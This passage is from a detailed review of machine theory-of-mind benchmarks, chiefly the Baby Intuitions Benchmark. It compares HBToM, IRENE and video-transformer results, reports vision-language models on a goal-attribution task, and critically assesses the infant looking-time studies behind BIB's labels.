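The answer to the complaint about labelled input is less certain. In 2021, Gandhi and colleagues thought that extending Bayesian planning to BIB would not be straightforward, because the method needed features that the benchmark didn't provide. Stojnić and colleagues repeated the point in 2023, after HBToM's results had appeared, noting that a video does not by itself identify the agents or objects in it. HBToM avoids this difficulty by reading the files, so its scores don't show that anyone has overcome it.

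Zhi-Xuan and colleagues write that HBToM could be extended to noisy images through Bayesian inverse graphics, which infers what scene could have produced an image. They report no results for such a version, so it is unclear how much of HBToM's lead over the baselines depends on the labelled files.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves see the work of building such a model as its main limitation. Someone has to describe the environment and the agents' behaviour fairly accurately, which gets harder as the setting becomes more realistic and the goals more complex. *AutoToM* (2025) is meant to reduce this work. Given a question about someone's mental state, it proposes a Bayesian model with the relevant variables, then adjusts the model step by step. It is designed for benchmarks that ask questions, a different task from scoring surprise at a moving shape, but it suggests that a person needn't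 always write the model by hand.

### What a fair comparison would hold constant

HBToM and the cloning baselines differ in at least four ways besides planning:

| What differs | HBToM | Cloning baselines | How to hold it constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Labelled scene files | Images | Give both the files, or give both the output of the same object detector |
| Rules of the grid | Written by hand | Learned from the background training | Have the planner learn its rules from the same episodes, or give the network the planner's route costs |
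| Implausible examples | Included in 220 synthetic episodes | None | Withhold them from both |
| Surprise score | Product of three plausibilities | Largest squared error | Score both models in both ways |

Changing one thing at a time would be more informative than matching everything at once. Moore and colleagues design their test scenes this way. In their object tasks, for example, they vary whether an object is familiar, how it moves and whether something hides it, so that they can trace a failure to one of these features. The same design would work for the models. If a network that reads the scene files still failed the preference items, its vision would not be the problem. If it was also told how much effort each route takes and still failed, route planning would not be the problem either, and it would most likely be missing the idea that an agent keeps wanting the same object.

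The surprise score is the easiest difference to remove. HBToM has a probability for every move, so it could average the possible moves into one predicted movement and use BIB's squared error. For two clearly separate routes, that error ranks a preference pair correctly whenever the probability of A is above 0.5, and HBToM's is 0.9. It ranks both multi-agent pairs correctly whenever A is more probable for the familiar agent than for the new one, and HBToM's probabilities are 0.9 and 0.5. HBToM should therefore keep most of its lead on these items without its tuned classifier. If it didn't, Bortoletto and colleagues' objection to its definition of surprise would be much stronger.

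HBToM's assumption that goals are objects should be tested separately. The test could add places as possible goals and have the model estimate π, the probability that agents pursue objects, from BIB's no-navigation preference episodes. In those episodes the objects change places from trial to trial, so a place would explain the agent's choices badly and π should rise towards 1. A planner that learned this and then passed the preference items would have done something much closer to what a network must do on the benchmark.

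Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also planned to test each surprise measure on its own. They expected none to be enough, because the goal measure doesn't help when there is only one object, and the efficiency measure doesn't help when an efficient agent changes its goal. Those tests would need no new training or episodes and would show how many of the nine scores depend on the tuned combination.

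## Have later neural networks closed the gap?

Later neural networks have closed part of the gap. Two of them learn from BIB's background episodes, as the original baselines did, and each overcomes one of the two failures those baselines shared. Hein and Diepold's video transformer scores 80.8% on preference items but 49.2% on multi-agent items. IRENE, a network by Bortoletto and colleagues, scores 48.5% on preference items and 74.9% on multi-agent items. No network trained on BIB's episodes has a published result that is good on both. HBToM, which uses a hand-written theory of agents, scores more than 99% on each.

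### What each network changes

BC-RNN averages its summaries of the eight familiarization trials before it takes in the current test frame. The video transformer works in a different order:

1. A convolutional network turns each frame into a 21-by-21 grid of patches and attaches each patch's coordinates.
2. From every familiarization frame, the program keeps only the three patches that changed most since the previous frame. BIB videos can last two minutes, and comparing every patch with every other would take too much memory.
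3. An attention block compares the first frame of the test trial with the patches kept from each familiarization trial. Attention lets each part of one input draw information from the parts of another that are most relevant to it. The network then averages the results over the trials.
4. A second block relates the parts of the test scene to one another, and a third takes in the agent's steps so far in the test trial.
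5. The network outputs a map of where the agent may be next and an image of the next frame. Only the map counts towards the surprise score.

The network gets no recorded actions, and Hein and Diepold didn't pretrain its image encoder separately. It has about 772,000 adjustable weights, fewer than either cloning baseline (about 926,000 and 986,000), so its better scores don't come from being larger.

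IRENE reads BIB's scene files instead of images and turns each frame into a graph with one node for every entity. A node holds the entity's type (which can be "agent"), position, colour and shape. Edges record spatial relations, such as one entity being somewhere to the right of another or directly next to it. A graph network updates each node with information from its neighbours, using different weights for each kind of relation, and then averages the nodes into one vector per frame. A transformer combines these vectors with the agent's actions to produce a summary of each trial. Like BC-RNN, IRENE then averages the eight summaries and passes the result to a feed-forward network with the current test frame.

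| | BC-RNN | Video transformer | IRENE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Images and recorded actions | Images | Labelled entities and recorded actions |
| Reads a familiarization trial with | A recurrent network | Attention from the test scene | A transformer |
| Compares familiarization with the test scene | After averaging the trials | Before averaging the trials | After averaging the trials |
| Uses from the test trial | The current frame | The first frame and all steps so far | The current frame |
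| Predicts | One movement | A map of positions and the next frame | One position |

### The split result

Li and colleagues tested a third network on BIB. Their transformer predicts the pixels of the next frame from the test frames so far and a single familiarization trial chosen at random. They trained it on BIB's background episodes together with those of their own benchmark. These are the accuracies of the three networks, in percent, with the first two scored by their largest error:

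| Task or subtest | Video transformer | IRENE | Li and colleagues' transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 80.8 | 48.5 | 73.7 |
| Multi-agent | 49.2 | 74.9 | 50.2 |
| Irrational agent | 34.1 | 85.7 | 80.4 |
| No barrier | 97.9 | 78.4 | 97.9 |
| Inconsequential barrier | 91.9 | 52.4 | 57.3 |
| Blocking barrier | 64.2 | 83.5 | 21.4 |

All three score at least 96% on path control and time control, where predicting the shortest route is enough.

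HBToM's results left open how much having to work out what is in an image lowers the baselines' scores. IRENE is given the identity and position of everything in the scene and still does no better than guessing on preferences, so labelled input is not enough to fix that failure.

Li and colleagues attribute the better preference scores of their own network and the video transformer to attention. But IRENE also uses attention, so attention alone can't explain the difference. A more likely explanation is where each network applies it. In the two networks that pass, parts of the test scene can draw directly on the familiarization trials, so the network can match an object in the new scene to the one the agent reached before. IRENE and BC-RNN compress the familiarization trials into one vector before they process the objects' current positions. This is a guess, since the networks differ in other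 ways too, but it would be easy to test by giving IRENE the video transformer's kind of comparison and changing nothing else.

### An object preference that belongs to nobody

Hein and Diepold tested which parts of the familiarization the video transformer relies on. They gave it one trial, removed each patch in turn and measured how the gap between its two surprise scores changed. In 52.6% of cases, the most influential patch came from the trial's last two frames, when the agent reaches its object.

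The way the network selects patches probably helps here. An object that the agent never approaches doesn't change from frame to frame, so the network rarely selects its patches. The familiarization input then contains the chosen object and little of the other one. Li and colleagues' transformer has no such filter and still scores 73.7%, so the filter can't be necessary.

A network could pass the preference items with the rule "whoever is moving goes to the object that something reached before". This rule is better than BC-MLP's return to the old place because it follows the object when the object moves. But it ignores which agent is moving, so it can't separate multi-agent pairs, where both trips are to the same object. Both transformers score about 50% on those pairs. The video transformer also tends to redraw the familiar agent in place of the new one, which would be expected if it makes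 little use of the agent's identity.

Hein and Diepold compared the network's internal activity on the irrational-agent items after efficient and inefficient familiarization. The lowest layers responded differently to the two kinds of agent, but the difference almost vanished in the higher layers, so the network ended up treating both agents alike.

Hein and Diepold also trained simple linear models to read the positions of the agent, goal, key and lock from the network's internal activity. The models recovered these positions fairly accurately from some layers, and Hein and Diepold conclude that the network implicitly tracks the relevant categories. The evidence is weaker for keys and locks than for the agent. After using the key, the agent waits beside the lock for much of the trial, so a layer that encodes only the agent's position would often give roughly the right positions for the key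 and lock too. In the frames that the network predicts for these items, the barrier vanishes although nobody has used the key, which suggests that the network hasn't learned the connection between using the key and removing the barrier.

### What IRENE learns from each training task

Bortoletto and colleagues trained IRENE on all 15 combinations of BIB's four background tasks. They interpret IRENE's results as a sign that it relies less on simple rules than earlier networks do and combines what it learned from separate tasks. The 15 results support this interpretation for some items and count against it for others.

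The strongest evidence that combining types of training episode helps comes from the multi-agent task. Only three of the 15 networks score above 56% on it, and all three had trained on both the preference episodes and the multiple-agent episodes. Bortoletto and colleagues' suggestion that the preference episodes supply knowledge of navigation can't be right, because the single-object episodes contain far more travel, and adding those to the multiple-agent episodes leaves the score at 50.3%. The preference episodes more likely give the networks practice in using the familiarization trials, which no other type of episode requires.

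The irrational-agent scores fit this explanation. A network trained only on single-object episodes scores 66.7%. Adding the preference episodes raises the score to 88.2%, although agents in those episodes barely move and never take a detour. However, as with BC-MLP, the network may be responding to the barrier rather than to the detours.

The instrumental items are where the claim about simple rules is weakest:

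| Training tasks | No barrier | Inconsequential barrier | Blocking barrier | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 78.4 | 52.4 | 83.5 | 71.5 |
| Instrumental only | 78.5 | 52.1 | 84.4 | 71.7 |
| Single-object only | 89.8 | 95.5 | 75.8 | 87.0 |

IRENE does just as well on the blocking-barrier items after training on the instrumental episodes alone. It therefore isn't combining the use of keys, from those episodes, with navigation, from the single-object episodes, as Bortoletto and colleagues say the items require.

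The network trained only on single-object episodes, which had no keys, locks or green barriers, has the highest instrumental average of the 15 and also beats the video transformer's 84.7%. Predicting that the agent will go straight to the object explains the network's scores on the first two subtests, but not its 75.8% on the blocking barrier, where that rule should give 50%.

One possible reason is that the network is uncertain when the object is enclosed. It has learned that agents go around walls, so if it treats the green barrier as a wall, it has no route to the enclosed object to predict, and a vague prediction is never very far from what the agent does. When the object is open, the network confidently predicts a direct trip and makes a large error as the agent heads for the key. The open version then gets the higher surprise score, which is correct. So the subtest that looked hardest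 to pass by a simple rule also has a shortcut, and that shortcut may account for much of IRENE's 83.5%. Including keys in training raises accuracy by about 8 points on the blocking barrier and lowers it by 43 on the inconsequential one.

On a more generous interpretation, IRENE's three scores would also fit a network whose predictions strongly favour a trip to the key when the barrier encloses the object, favour neither route when the barrier is harmless, and mostly favour a direct trip when there is no barrier. Scoring by the mean error supports this a little, because it raises the blocking-barrier result to 99.4% and leaves the inconsequential one at 52.4%. The network would then only partly understand what the key is for, since full understanding would also lead it to predict a direct trip when the barrier blocks nothing.

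### How secure are IRENE's gains?

IRENE's multi-agent result depends on details of the network that have no obvious connection with preferences. Bortoletto and colleagues changed one part at a time:

| Version of IRENE | Multi-agent | Irrational agent | Path control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 74.9 | 85.7 | 98.1 |
| Recurrent network instead of the transformer | 49.7 | 52.4 | 97.3 |
| Simpler graph layers | 50.3 | 89.3 | 94.7 |
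| Only local relations (what is next to what) | 98.0 | 99.4 | 31.8 |

Two of the changes lower the multi-agent score to chance. The last change raises the multi-agent and irrational-agent scores to almost 100%, but lowers the path-control score far below chance. Bortoletto and colleagues attribute this drop to local relations leaving many nodes isolated, including the agent's, so the network lacks information about obstacles. But a network that can't distinguish a direct path from a detour has no obvious way to recognise an inefficient agent.

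IRENE's test script may be responsible, because it appears to count ties as correct. Multi-agent pairs, like irrational-agent pairs, can show the same trip twice, so a network that ignored both the familiarization and the agent's appearance could tie on both tasks and score close to 100%. The paper doesn't report the number of ties, so it is unknown whether this happened. Counting them would take minutes and would also show whether ties inflate the full network's scores of 74.9% and 85.7%.

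Even so, there is some evidence that the gains are not entirely an artefact. The video transformer follows the object when it moves, and IRENE's multi-agent score depends on the two training tasks that should matter. But neither network has learned a preference that both follows the object and is specific to one agent.

### Getting a surprise score from a current model

No current frontier model has a published score on BIB or AGENT. The networks above are tiny by comparison and learned only from simple animations, so their failures don't show how a large multimodal model would do. AGENT is also difficult to run. Bortoletto and colleagues wanted to test IRENE on it, but they found no released code for the benchmark or its models and could not reproduce the method from the paper.

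Anyone who wanted to run such a test would first have to decide what counts as surprise. There are three main options:

- **Prediction error.** The evaluator scores a video model much as BIB scores its baselines, either in pixels or, as in the V-JEPA experiments of Garrido and colleagues, in abstract features. Errors about irrelevant details also count.
- **A rating.** The model watches one version and gives a number for how surprising it was, as AGENT's human raters did. The evaluator then compares the two numbers. Models may often give both versions the same round number, so the rule for ties matters.
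- **A forced choice.** The model sees the familiarization and picks the likelier of two continuations. This gives an accuracy directly, but the model can compare the options and notice what differs between them, which BIB's networks never get to do. The evaluator also has to vary the order of the options in case the model favours the first.

The methods can give different results for reasons unrelated to understanding agents. In tests of intuitive physics, Garrido and colleagues found that models that predict abstract features did well, while models that predict pixels and multimodal language models that answer in text scored closer to chance.

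Video length is a practical problem for video models, because one that can process only a few seconds at a time would receive the test trial without the familiarization. It could still pass path control, but it would have no information about the agent's preference.

Recent tests of video models have mostly concerned physics. *LeWorldModel* includes one environment in which an agent travels through two rooms towards a goal, but the violations are a sudden change of colour and a jump to a random position. A violation in which the agent changed its destination would be much closer to BIB.

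### Current models on similar items

The closest test of large models is a forced-choice task in Treger and Ullman (2025), *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding*. It uses 200 short videos made for the paper and modelled on Woodward's experiment. In half of them, a person or animal walks to one of two objects. In the other half, a pendulum knocks a ball or similar item towards one of them. The objects then swap places, and the viewer picks which of two images is the likelier continuation. The intended answer is that the person or animal goes to the same object as before, while the knocked item goes to the same place.

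Treger and Ullman tested 200 adults, each on a single video, and eight vision-language models, several of them released in early 2026 or shortly before. They report the accuracy in each condition. The table converts those figures into how often each chose the same object, which makes it easier to see who distinguishes the two kinds of actor:

| | Living actor | Pushed thing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
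| Adults | 75% | 19% | 56 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 85% | 12% | 73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63% | 10% | 53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84% | 42% | 42 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37% | 6% | 31 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53% | 50% | 3 |
| Qwen VL Max | 48% | 51% | −3 |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 40% | −5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 41% | 53% | −12 |

With 100 videos per condition, the standard error of each difference is at most about 7 points. The top four models clearly distinguish living actors from pushed things, while the bottom four show no reliable sign of doing so. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the same object six times as often for living actors as for pushed things, so its 37% need not mean that it fails to understand goals. It is sensitive to the kind of actor but also has a strong general tendency to choose the same place.

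On this task, the best models of early 2026 had reached the level of adults. Qwen 3.5 Plus was more accurate than the adults in both conditions, though not significantly, and Gemini 3.1 Pro didn't differ significantly from them in either. Treger and Ullman, however, stress the models' shortfall, given how much data they train on.

That doesn't show how they would do on BIB. The videos show recognisable girls and dogs, so a model can use what it learned about people and animals in training, and Woodward's experiment is famous enough to be in its training text. BIB's agents are plain shapes whose goals can be inferred only from their movements. The videos also have no second agent, so they can't test whether a model distinguishes one agent's preference from another's.

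An experiment with small networks in the same paper is relevant to what BIB's networks lack. Treger and Ullman trained pairs of networks to predict whether an actor would go left or right. The networks were identical, except that one also received a label marking each actor as animate or inanimate. With 320 training examples, the network with the label reached 100% and the other about 80%. With new actors, the scores were 100% and 65%. The label had no built-in meaning, so the network had to learn what followed from it. This is good evidence that having the right category makes the rule easy to learn. The task is easier than BIB's, though, because the training examples already showed actors following objects that had swapped places.

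*Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* (Ying, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can name an agent's goal in animations of two simple shapes that help, hinder or ignore each other. People identified the goals correctly 78% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro and a trained graph network did worse, while a planning model with a physics simulator came close to people in three of four kinds of scene. Gemini 2.5 Pro is well behind current models, so its result is mainly of historical interest.

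*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to infer simulated pedestrians' desires and beliefs from their movement and output them explicitly before predicting each pedestrian's destination. The prediction uses only those outputs and the current path, so a researcher can change a desire and check whether the predicted destination changes to match, which it generally does. In BC-RNN or IRENE, by contrast, nobody knows which part of the context embedding holds the preference, if any part does. Training the pedestrian network requires correct labels for desires and beliefs. The desire labels could be produced for BIB, because its generating program specifies which object each agent prefers, but nobody has published a BIB score for such a network.

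### Eight social tasks built on the same framework

Li and colleagues extended BIB's format to agents that interact. Their suite has eight tasks with 1,000 episodes each, and twelve background training tasks that again contain only expected outcomes. It goes beyond BIB in testing beliefs. The table gives the accuracy of their transformer, in percent:

| Task | What a viewer should expect | Accuracy |
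|---|---|---|
| Approach: social | An agent copies the movements of the agent it had approached earlier | 38.6 |
| Approach: instrumental | The same copying is less expected when the movement could also be a trip to an object | 50.2 |
| Object goal: agent | A shape that moves by itself keeps going to the same object | 40.8 |
| Object goal: object | A shape that moves only when a spinner hits it has no preferred object | 53.5 |
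| True belief | An agent that saw its object move looks in the new room | 97.5 |
| False belief | An agent that missed the move looks in the old room | 2.4 |
| Helping | An agent approaches one that helped it, not a bystander | 60.7 |
| Hindering | An agent approaches a bystander, not one that hindered it | 58.3 |

The network scored 97.5% on true belief and 2.4% on false belief, which shows that it predicts the agent will go wherever the object really is, whatever the agent has seen. The true-belief score alone would not have revealed this, so it is useful to pair items that need opposite answers. Li and colleagues add that the network may not have learned that a wall can block an agent's view.

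The helping and hindering scores are above chance, and the predicted frames suggest that they sometimes understate what the network learned. In one hindering episode, the network correctly predicted which agent the main agent would approach but showed the main agent arriving from the wrong side. In the training episodes with hindering, the main agent always started near the top of the grid, and the network's predictions seem to have followed that pattern.

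The network scores 21.4% on BIB's blocking barrier for a similar reason. It predicts that the green barrier will fade after a certain number of frames, whether or not the agent has reached the lock. This timing was about right in training, where the key was close by, but the agent has farther to go in the test.

The transformer by Li and colleagues is the only model with published scores on the suite. Li and colleagues did not run the earlier BIB models, most of which track the position of a single agent and would need changes to handle several. They also did not test infants on these videos. The expected answers come from other experiments with infants and toddlers, and the answers for the approach tasks rest partly on unpublished work.

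## Do infants give the answers the benchmark counts as correct?

BIB's answers come from experiments with infants, but most of those experiments used hands, puppets or toys seen from the front. Infants might respond differently to plain shapes on a grid seen from above, so Stojnić and colleagues showed some of BIB's own videos to 11-month-olds. The infants gave the benchmark's answer on the preference and efficiency tasks. On the other four tasks, the researchers found no reliable difference in either direction.

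### Timing infants' looks over Zoom

The first experiment had 26 infants and covered only two tasks, preference and efficiency, with 24 infants on each. The researchers preregistered the second experiment, fixing its design and analysis in advance. It covered six tasks, with 58 infants in 288 sessions, and 32 of them completed all six tasks.

The infants watched the videos at home. After eight familiarization trials, each infant saw both the expected and the unexpected outcome, in an order that varied between infants. The video froze when the agent reached an object, and the last frame stayed on the screen for up to a minute, or until the infant had looked away for two seconds. Parents kept their eyes closed to avoid influencing the infant, and the experimenter who timed the looks didn't know which trial was playing.

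In the first experiment, according to an early report by Gandhi and colleagues, infants looked for an average of 8.5 seconds when the agent went to the other object and 5.3 seconds when it went to its preferred one (p = .040). They looked for 12.5 seconds at the inefficient path and 8.0 seconds at the efficient one (p = .016). But the inefficient path took longer, so infants had more to watch. When the researchers counted only looking after the video had ended, the differences shrank and were no longer significant (p = .090 for preference and .159 for efficiency).

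The second experiment dealt with this problem on the efficiency task by matching the lengths of the two test videos. These are its results:

| Task | Infants | Which outcome BIB treats as more surprising | Which one infants looked at longer | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed (BIB's preference task) | 48 | The trip to the other object | The trip to the other object | .049 |
| Multi-agent | 49 | The familiar agent's trip to the other object, compared with a new agent's | The new agent's trip, but not reliably | .071 |
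| Inaccessible goal | 47 | The trip to the other object when the preferred one is within reach | No clear difference | .891 |
| Efficient agent | 47 | The detour | The detour | .008 |
| Inefficient agent | 49 | Neither | The detour, but not reliably | .119 |
| Instrumental action | 48 | The trip to a key that the agent doesn't need | No clear difference | .853 |

The preference result is only just significant, and it would not remain significant after a correction for running six tests. The main evidence for it is that the first experiment found the same thing. The efficiency result is stronger, and it no longer depends on the length of the videos.

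### How much a null result means

Raz, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), in *An Asynchronous, Hands-Off Workflow for Looking Time Experiments With Infants*, repeated four classic experiments over Zoom with 134 infants in total. Three of the findings replicated. Infants looked longer at inefficient jumps, at agents that switched goals and at objects that floated without support, though the effect for goals was weak (p = .045 in a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction). Infants did not look longer when one solid object seemed to pass through another, although they have in laboratory studies. The researchers suggest that infants may have weaker expectations about solidity in videos than with real objects. A null result on BIB could also be due to the use of video.

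Efficiency was the most robust of the four. Raz and colleagues also tested it with no experimenter present. Parents ended the trials, and software coded where the infants looked. The 112 infants in the analysis again looked longer at the inefficient action (p = .001).

Over Zoom, however, they estimate that a study needs about 80 infants to have an 80% chance of detecting this effect, compared with about 20 in the laboratory. With 48 infants, as in BIB's second experiment, the chance would be only about 50% to 60%. So even if infants had all five of the expectations that the table attributes to them, a study of this size would probably miss about two, which is not far from the three that BIB's experiment missed.

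The meta-analysis by Kunin and colleagues, which includes the BIB data, found similar results. Infants looked longer at the unexpected outcome in 62 of 76 studies, so the method does measure something. But when the researchers corrected for possible publication bias, the average standardised effect fell from 0.29 to between 0.17 and 0.23. BIB's infants were also near the top of the age range, where effects tended to be smaller.

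The null results are therefore weak evidence that infants lack these expectations. But sample size doesn't fully explain the results, because the difference was in the wrong direction on the multi-agent task and close to zero on two others. Stojnić and colleagues offer a different explanation for each task, and these explanations are relevant to what the items test in machines.

### The new agent

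In the infant version of the multi-agent task, both test videos end at the object that the familiar agent had not preferred. The new agent appears for the first time in the video labelled expected. Stojnić and colleagues suggest that infants simply looked at the new agent. The study by Buresh and Woodward that inspired the task avoided this problem by showing the new actor in both test outcomes.

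This makes the item a flawed test of infants, because novelty and surprise have opposite effects. A machine can have the same problem if an unfamiliar shape raises its prediction error. A benchmark should therefore report pairs that end at the preferred object separately from pairs that end at the other one.

### The changed layout

On the inaccessible-goal task, walls enclose the preferred object for the first time in the test trial. Infants may have found that change surprising and so looked longer at the outcome that should be unsurprising. They may also have treated the new layout as a different place and not assumed that the agent's goal still applied there. Stojnić and colleagues cite an earlier study in which ten-month-olds' use of an actor's past behaviour depended on the context.

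A weakness of the second explanation is that the layout had already been changing throughout familiarization while the agent kept choosing the same object, so infants had seen eight demonstrations that its preference carried over. They may never have learned the preference, because the objects and barriers moved around too much. The multi-agent task has the same kind of familiarization, so this could explain both null results. Nobody has tested this by using the varied familiarization and then showing the familiar agent going to each of the two objects, with both in reach.

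When the item is used to test a machine, the correct answer depends on assuming that preferences persist when the surroundings change. That assumption is sensible after eight consistent choices, but the infant data give no reason to think infants know it to be true.

### The inefficient agent

Unlike BIB's own irrational-agent pairs, the infant task shows the inefficient agent in both videos and compares an efficient path with a detour. Infants looked somewhat longer at the detour, but the difference was not significant. It was also not significantly smaller than the difference for the efficient agent (p = .484). Stojnić and colleagues conclude that infants expect efficiency by default, even from an agent that has been inefficient, at least in new surroundings. That conclusion goes beyond the data, because the first result was not significant and failing to find a difference between two tasks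 doesn't show that infants treat them alike.

An earlier preprint by Stojnić and colleagues contains a post hoc analysis, which they had not planned in advance, of the infants who saw both tasks. The table shows how much longer infants looked at the detour than at the efficient path:

| Task seen first | Efficient agent | Inefficient agent |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient agent (23 infants) | 3.6 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
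| Inefficient agent (22 infants) | 1.5 seconds | 2.7 seconds |

The preprint suggests that seeing the efficient agent first helped infants recognise the other agent as different. But in both groups the effect was larger in whichever task came first, so infants may just have become less interested in detours.

The same averages give a rough version of BIB's own comparison. Infants looked at the detour for about 10.4 seconds after efficient familiarization and 9.4 seconds after inefficient familiarization. The difference is in the direction BIB requires but is small, and neither paper reports a test of it.

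The literature behind the label is also unsettled. In 2021, Gandhi and colleagues cited Liu and Spelke (2017) for the claim that infants form no expectations about an agent that has been inefficient from the start, so they criticised the baselines for predicting efficiency from every agent. Two years later, Stojnić and colleagues cited the same study as showing that infants do expect efficiency from such an agent when a new obstacle appears, and they criticised the baselines for not predicting efficiency from every agent.

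BIB's pair is still defensible without infant data, because eight needless detours are good evidence that the agent will make another. But the pair shouldn't count as a test of whether a machine resembles an infant.

### The unfamiliar key

In earlier experiments on instrumental actions, infants either knew how the tool worked or got to try it first. The infants tested on BIB had no experience of its key beyond the eight familiarization trials, and may not have understood what the key did.

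Another post hoc comparison in the preprint divides the infants by whether their looking time had halved during familiarization. The 21 infants whose looking time had halved looked longer at the unnecessary trip to the key (7.1 seconds against 5.3), while the other 27 looked longer at the direct trip to the object (10.0 seconds against 8.8). These differences cancel, so the infants overall showed almost no difference. The first group might have needed less time to take in a complicated display.

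However, the researchers found no such relation on the other five tasks, so it could be due to chance. Kunin and colleagues also looked for the relation in 603 infants from 21 studies with a fixed number of familiarization trials. Infants whose looking time had halved responded more strongly to visually new events, but their responses to unexpected events were no stronger.

This null result only slightly weakens the item as a test of machines. A network gets 4,000 background episodes in which the key removes the barrier, and an observer who knows this can infer that going to the key is pointless when nothing is in the way. However, the item lacks an infant standard to compare the network with. Stojnić and colleagues suggest making the key's effect easier to see, for example by having objects change colour when the agent touches them.

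### Measuring the distance between infants and models

Stojnić and colleagues also ran retrained versions of BC-MLP, BC-RNN and the video model on the videos the infants had seen. Looking times are in seconds and prediction errors are not, so the researchers standardised both within each task by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. A score of 0.2 for the unexpected outcome means that the looking time or prediction error was 0.2 standard deviations above the task's average.

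They summarised the comparison with the root mean squared error over the six tasks:

distance = √[(1/6) × Σ (model's score − infants' score)²]

Both scores are for the unexpected outcome. The distance from infants was 0.297 for the video model, 0.319 for BC-RNN and 0.492 for BC-MLP. A model that scored 0 on every task, indicating no surprise, was closer to infants than all three, at 0.143. Stojnić and colleagues take this as evidence that the models have little in common with infants.

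The measure can't support that conclusion. If the model's score is always 0, the formula contains only the infants' scores, so 0.143 is the typical size of the infants' effects. Those effects are small because individual looking times vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the outcome. A model that responds more consistently will have scores far from the infants' even if both treat the same outcomes as surprising.

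A model that always gives the unexpected outcome one fixed surprise score and the expected outcome a lower one would have a standardised score of about 1 on every task. Since the infants' scores have a typical size of 0.143, this model's distance from them is at least 1 − 0.143, or about 0.86. It would rank below BC-MLP on this measure, although BC-MLP predicts that agents will return to old places.

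Stojnić and colleagues also compare the direction of surprise task by task, which is more informative. On the preference task, infants were more surprised by the trip to the non-preferred object, BC-MLP's surprise was higher for the trip to the preferred one, and the other two models showed no clear difference. On the efficient-agent task, all three models showed an effect in the same direction as the infants', but stronger. On the remaining tasks, the infants' responses are too uncertain to say whether the models match them.

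### Why infants have no pairwise accuracy

Infants' results are hard to compare with the models' percentages on each task, because infant studies compare average looking times across a group. If the difference is reliable, researchers conclude that infants in general have the expectation being tested. Gandhi and colleagues point out that no measure would put infants' performance at 100%.

One could count how many infants looked longer at the unexpected outcome. The published statistics allow an estimate, if the differences between an infant's two looking times roughly follow a normal distribution:

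| Task | Estimated share of infants who looked longer at the unexpected outcome |
|---|---|
| Goal-directed | 61% |
| Efficient agent | 66% |
| Multi-agent | 40% |

These figures reflect infants' looking times, which depend on more than what the infants expect, so they are not equivalent to pairwise accuracies. An infant may look away from a surprising video because of a noise in the room, or keep looking at a dull one because it came first. A share of 61% could mean that every infant has the expectation and looking time is a noisy sign of it, or that about a fifth of the infants have it and the rest look at random. A network's surprise score is not affected by distraction or viewing order in this way, so 61% from a network would mean that its predictions were wrong or uninformative on many pairs.

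The percentage would also depend on how many infants the researchers averaged before comparing. If the true effect on the goal-directed task is as large as the estimate, a single infant gives the benchmark's answer 61% of the time, but the average of 48 infants matches it about 98% of the time. Neither percentage is the obvious one to compare with a model's score.

The infants also saw only a few pairs of videos, which the researchers had chosen as the clearest examples, whereas BIB tests models on about 1,000 pairs per task. Even a perfect measure of surprise would therefore not show how infants do on the whole benchmark.

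### Norms, or claims about infants?

If BIB's labels describe what a sensible observer ought to expect, the null results matter little, because a trip to a useless key is odd whether or not an 11-month-old notices. Most adults would probably agree with most of the labels, but the BIB papers, unlike the AGENT paper, report no adult ratings to confirm this. Ratings would be easy to collect and most useful where the right answer is debatable. For instance, adults might disagree about whether an agent whose favourite object is walled in will settle for the other one or stay put.

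If the labels are claims about infants, BIB's own data support two of them. Earlier studies with other displays give some support to the multi-agent and instrumental labels. The inaccessible-goal label was more of an extrapolation from the start. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that they combined well-established findings with extensions meant to inform new infant studies. They are less careful in the abstract, where they write that infants achieve this kind of common sense by the end of their first year.

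The later papers move away from that position. In the preprint, observers "should" be more surprised by the unexpected outcomes, while in the published version they "may" be. The preprint also treats some null results as discoveries, for example that infants do not carry expectations about goals into new environments. The published paper describes the same results as failures that changes to the displays might fix. The data fit both the preprint's interpretation, which implies that some of BIB's labels are wrong about infants, and the published paper's, under which those labels may still prove right.

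The labels are easier to defend as norms, and that is enough for scoring a model. Showing that infants have knowledge the baselines lack requires a task on which infants succeed and the baselines fail. Gandhi and colleagues wrote in their early report that infants had succeeded on the same tasks that the models fail, but the models score above 95% on the efficiency items that the infants saw. Only the preference task meets the requirement, with p-values of .040 and .049 for the infants' result. Woodward's original experiment and its replications make that result more believable than it would be from the p-values alone. But Hein and Diepold's video transformer has since done well on the preference items, so at least one neural network now does well on the only task where infants had a clear advantage.
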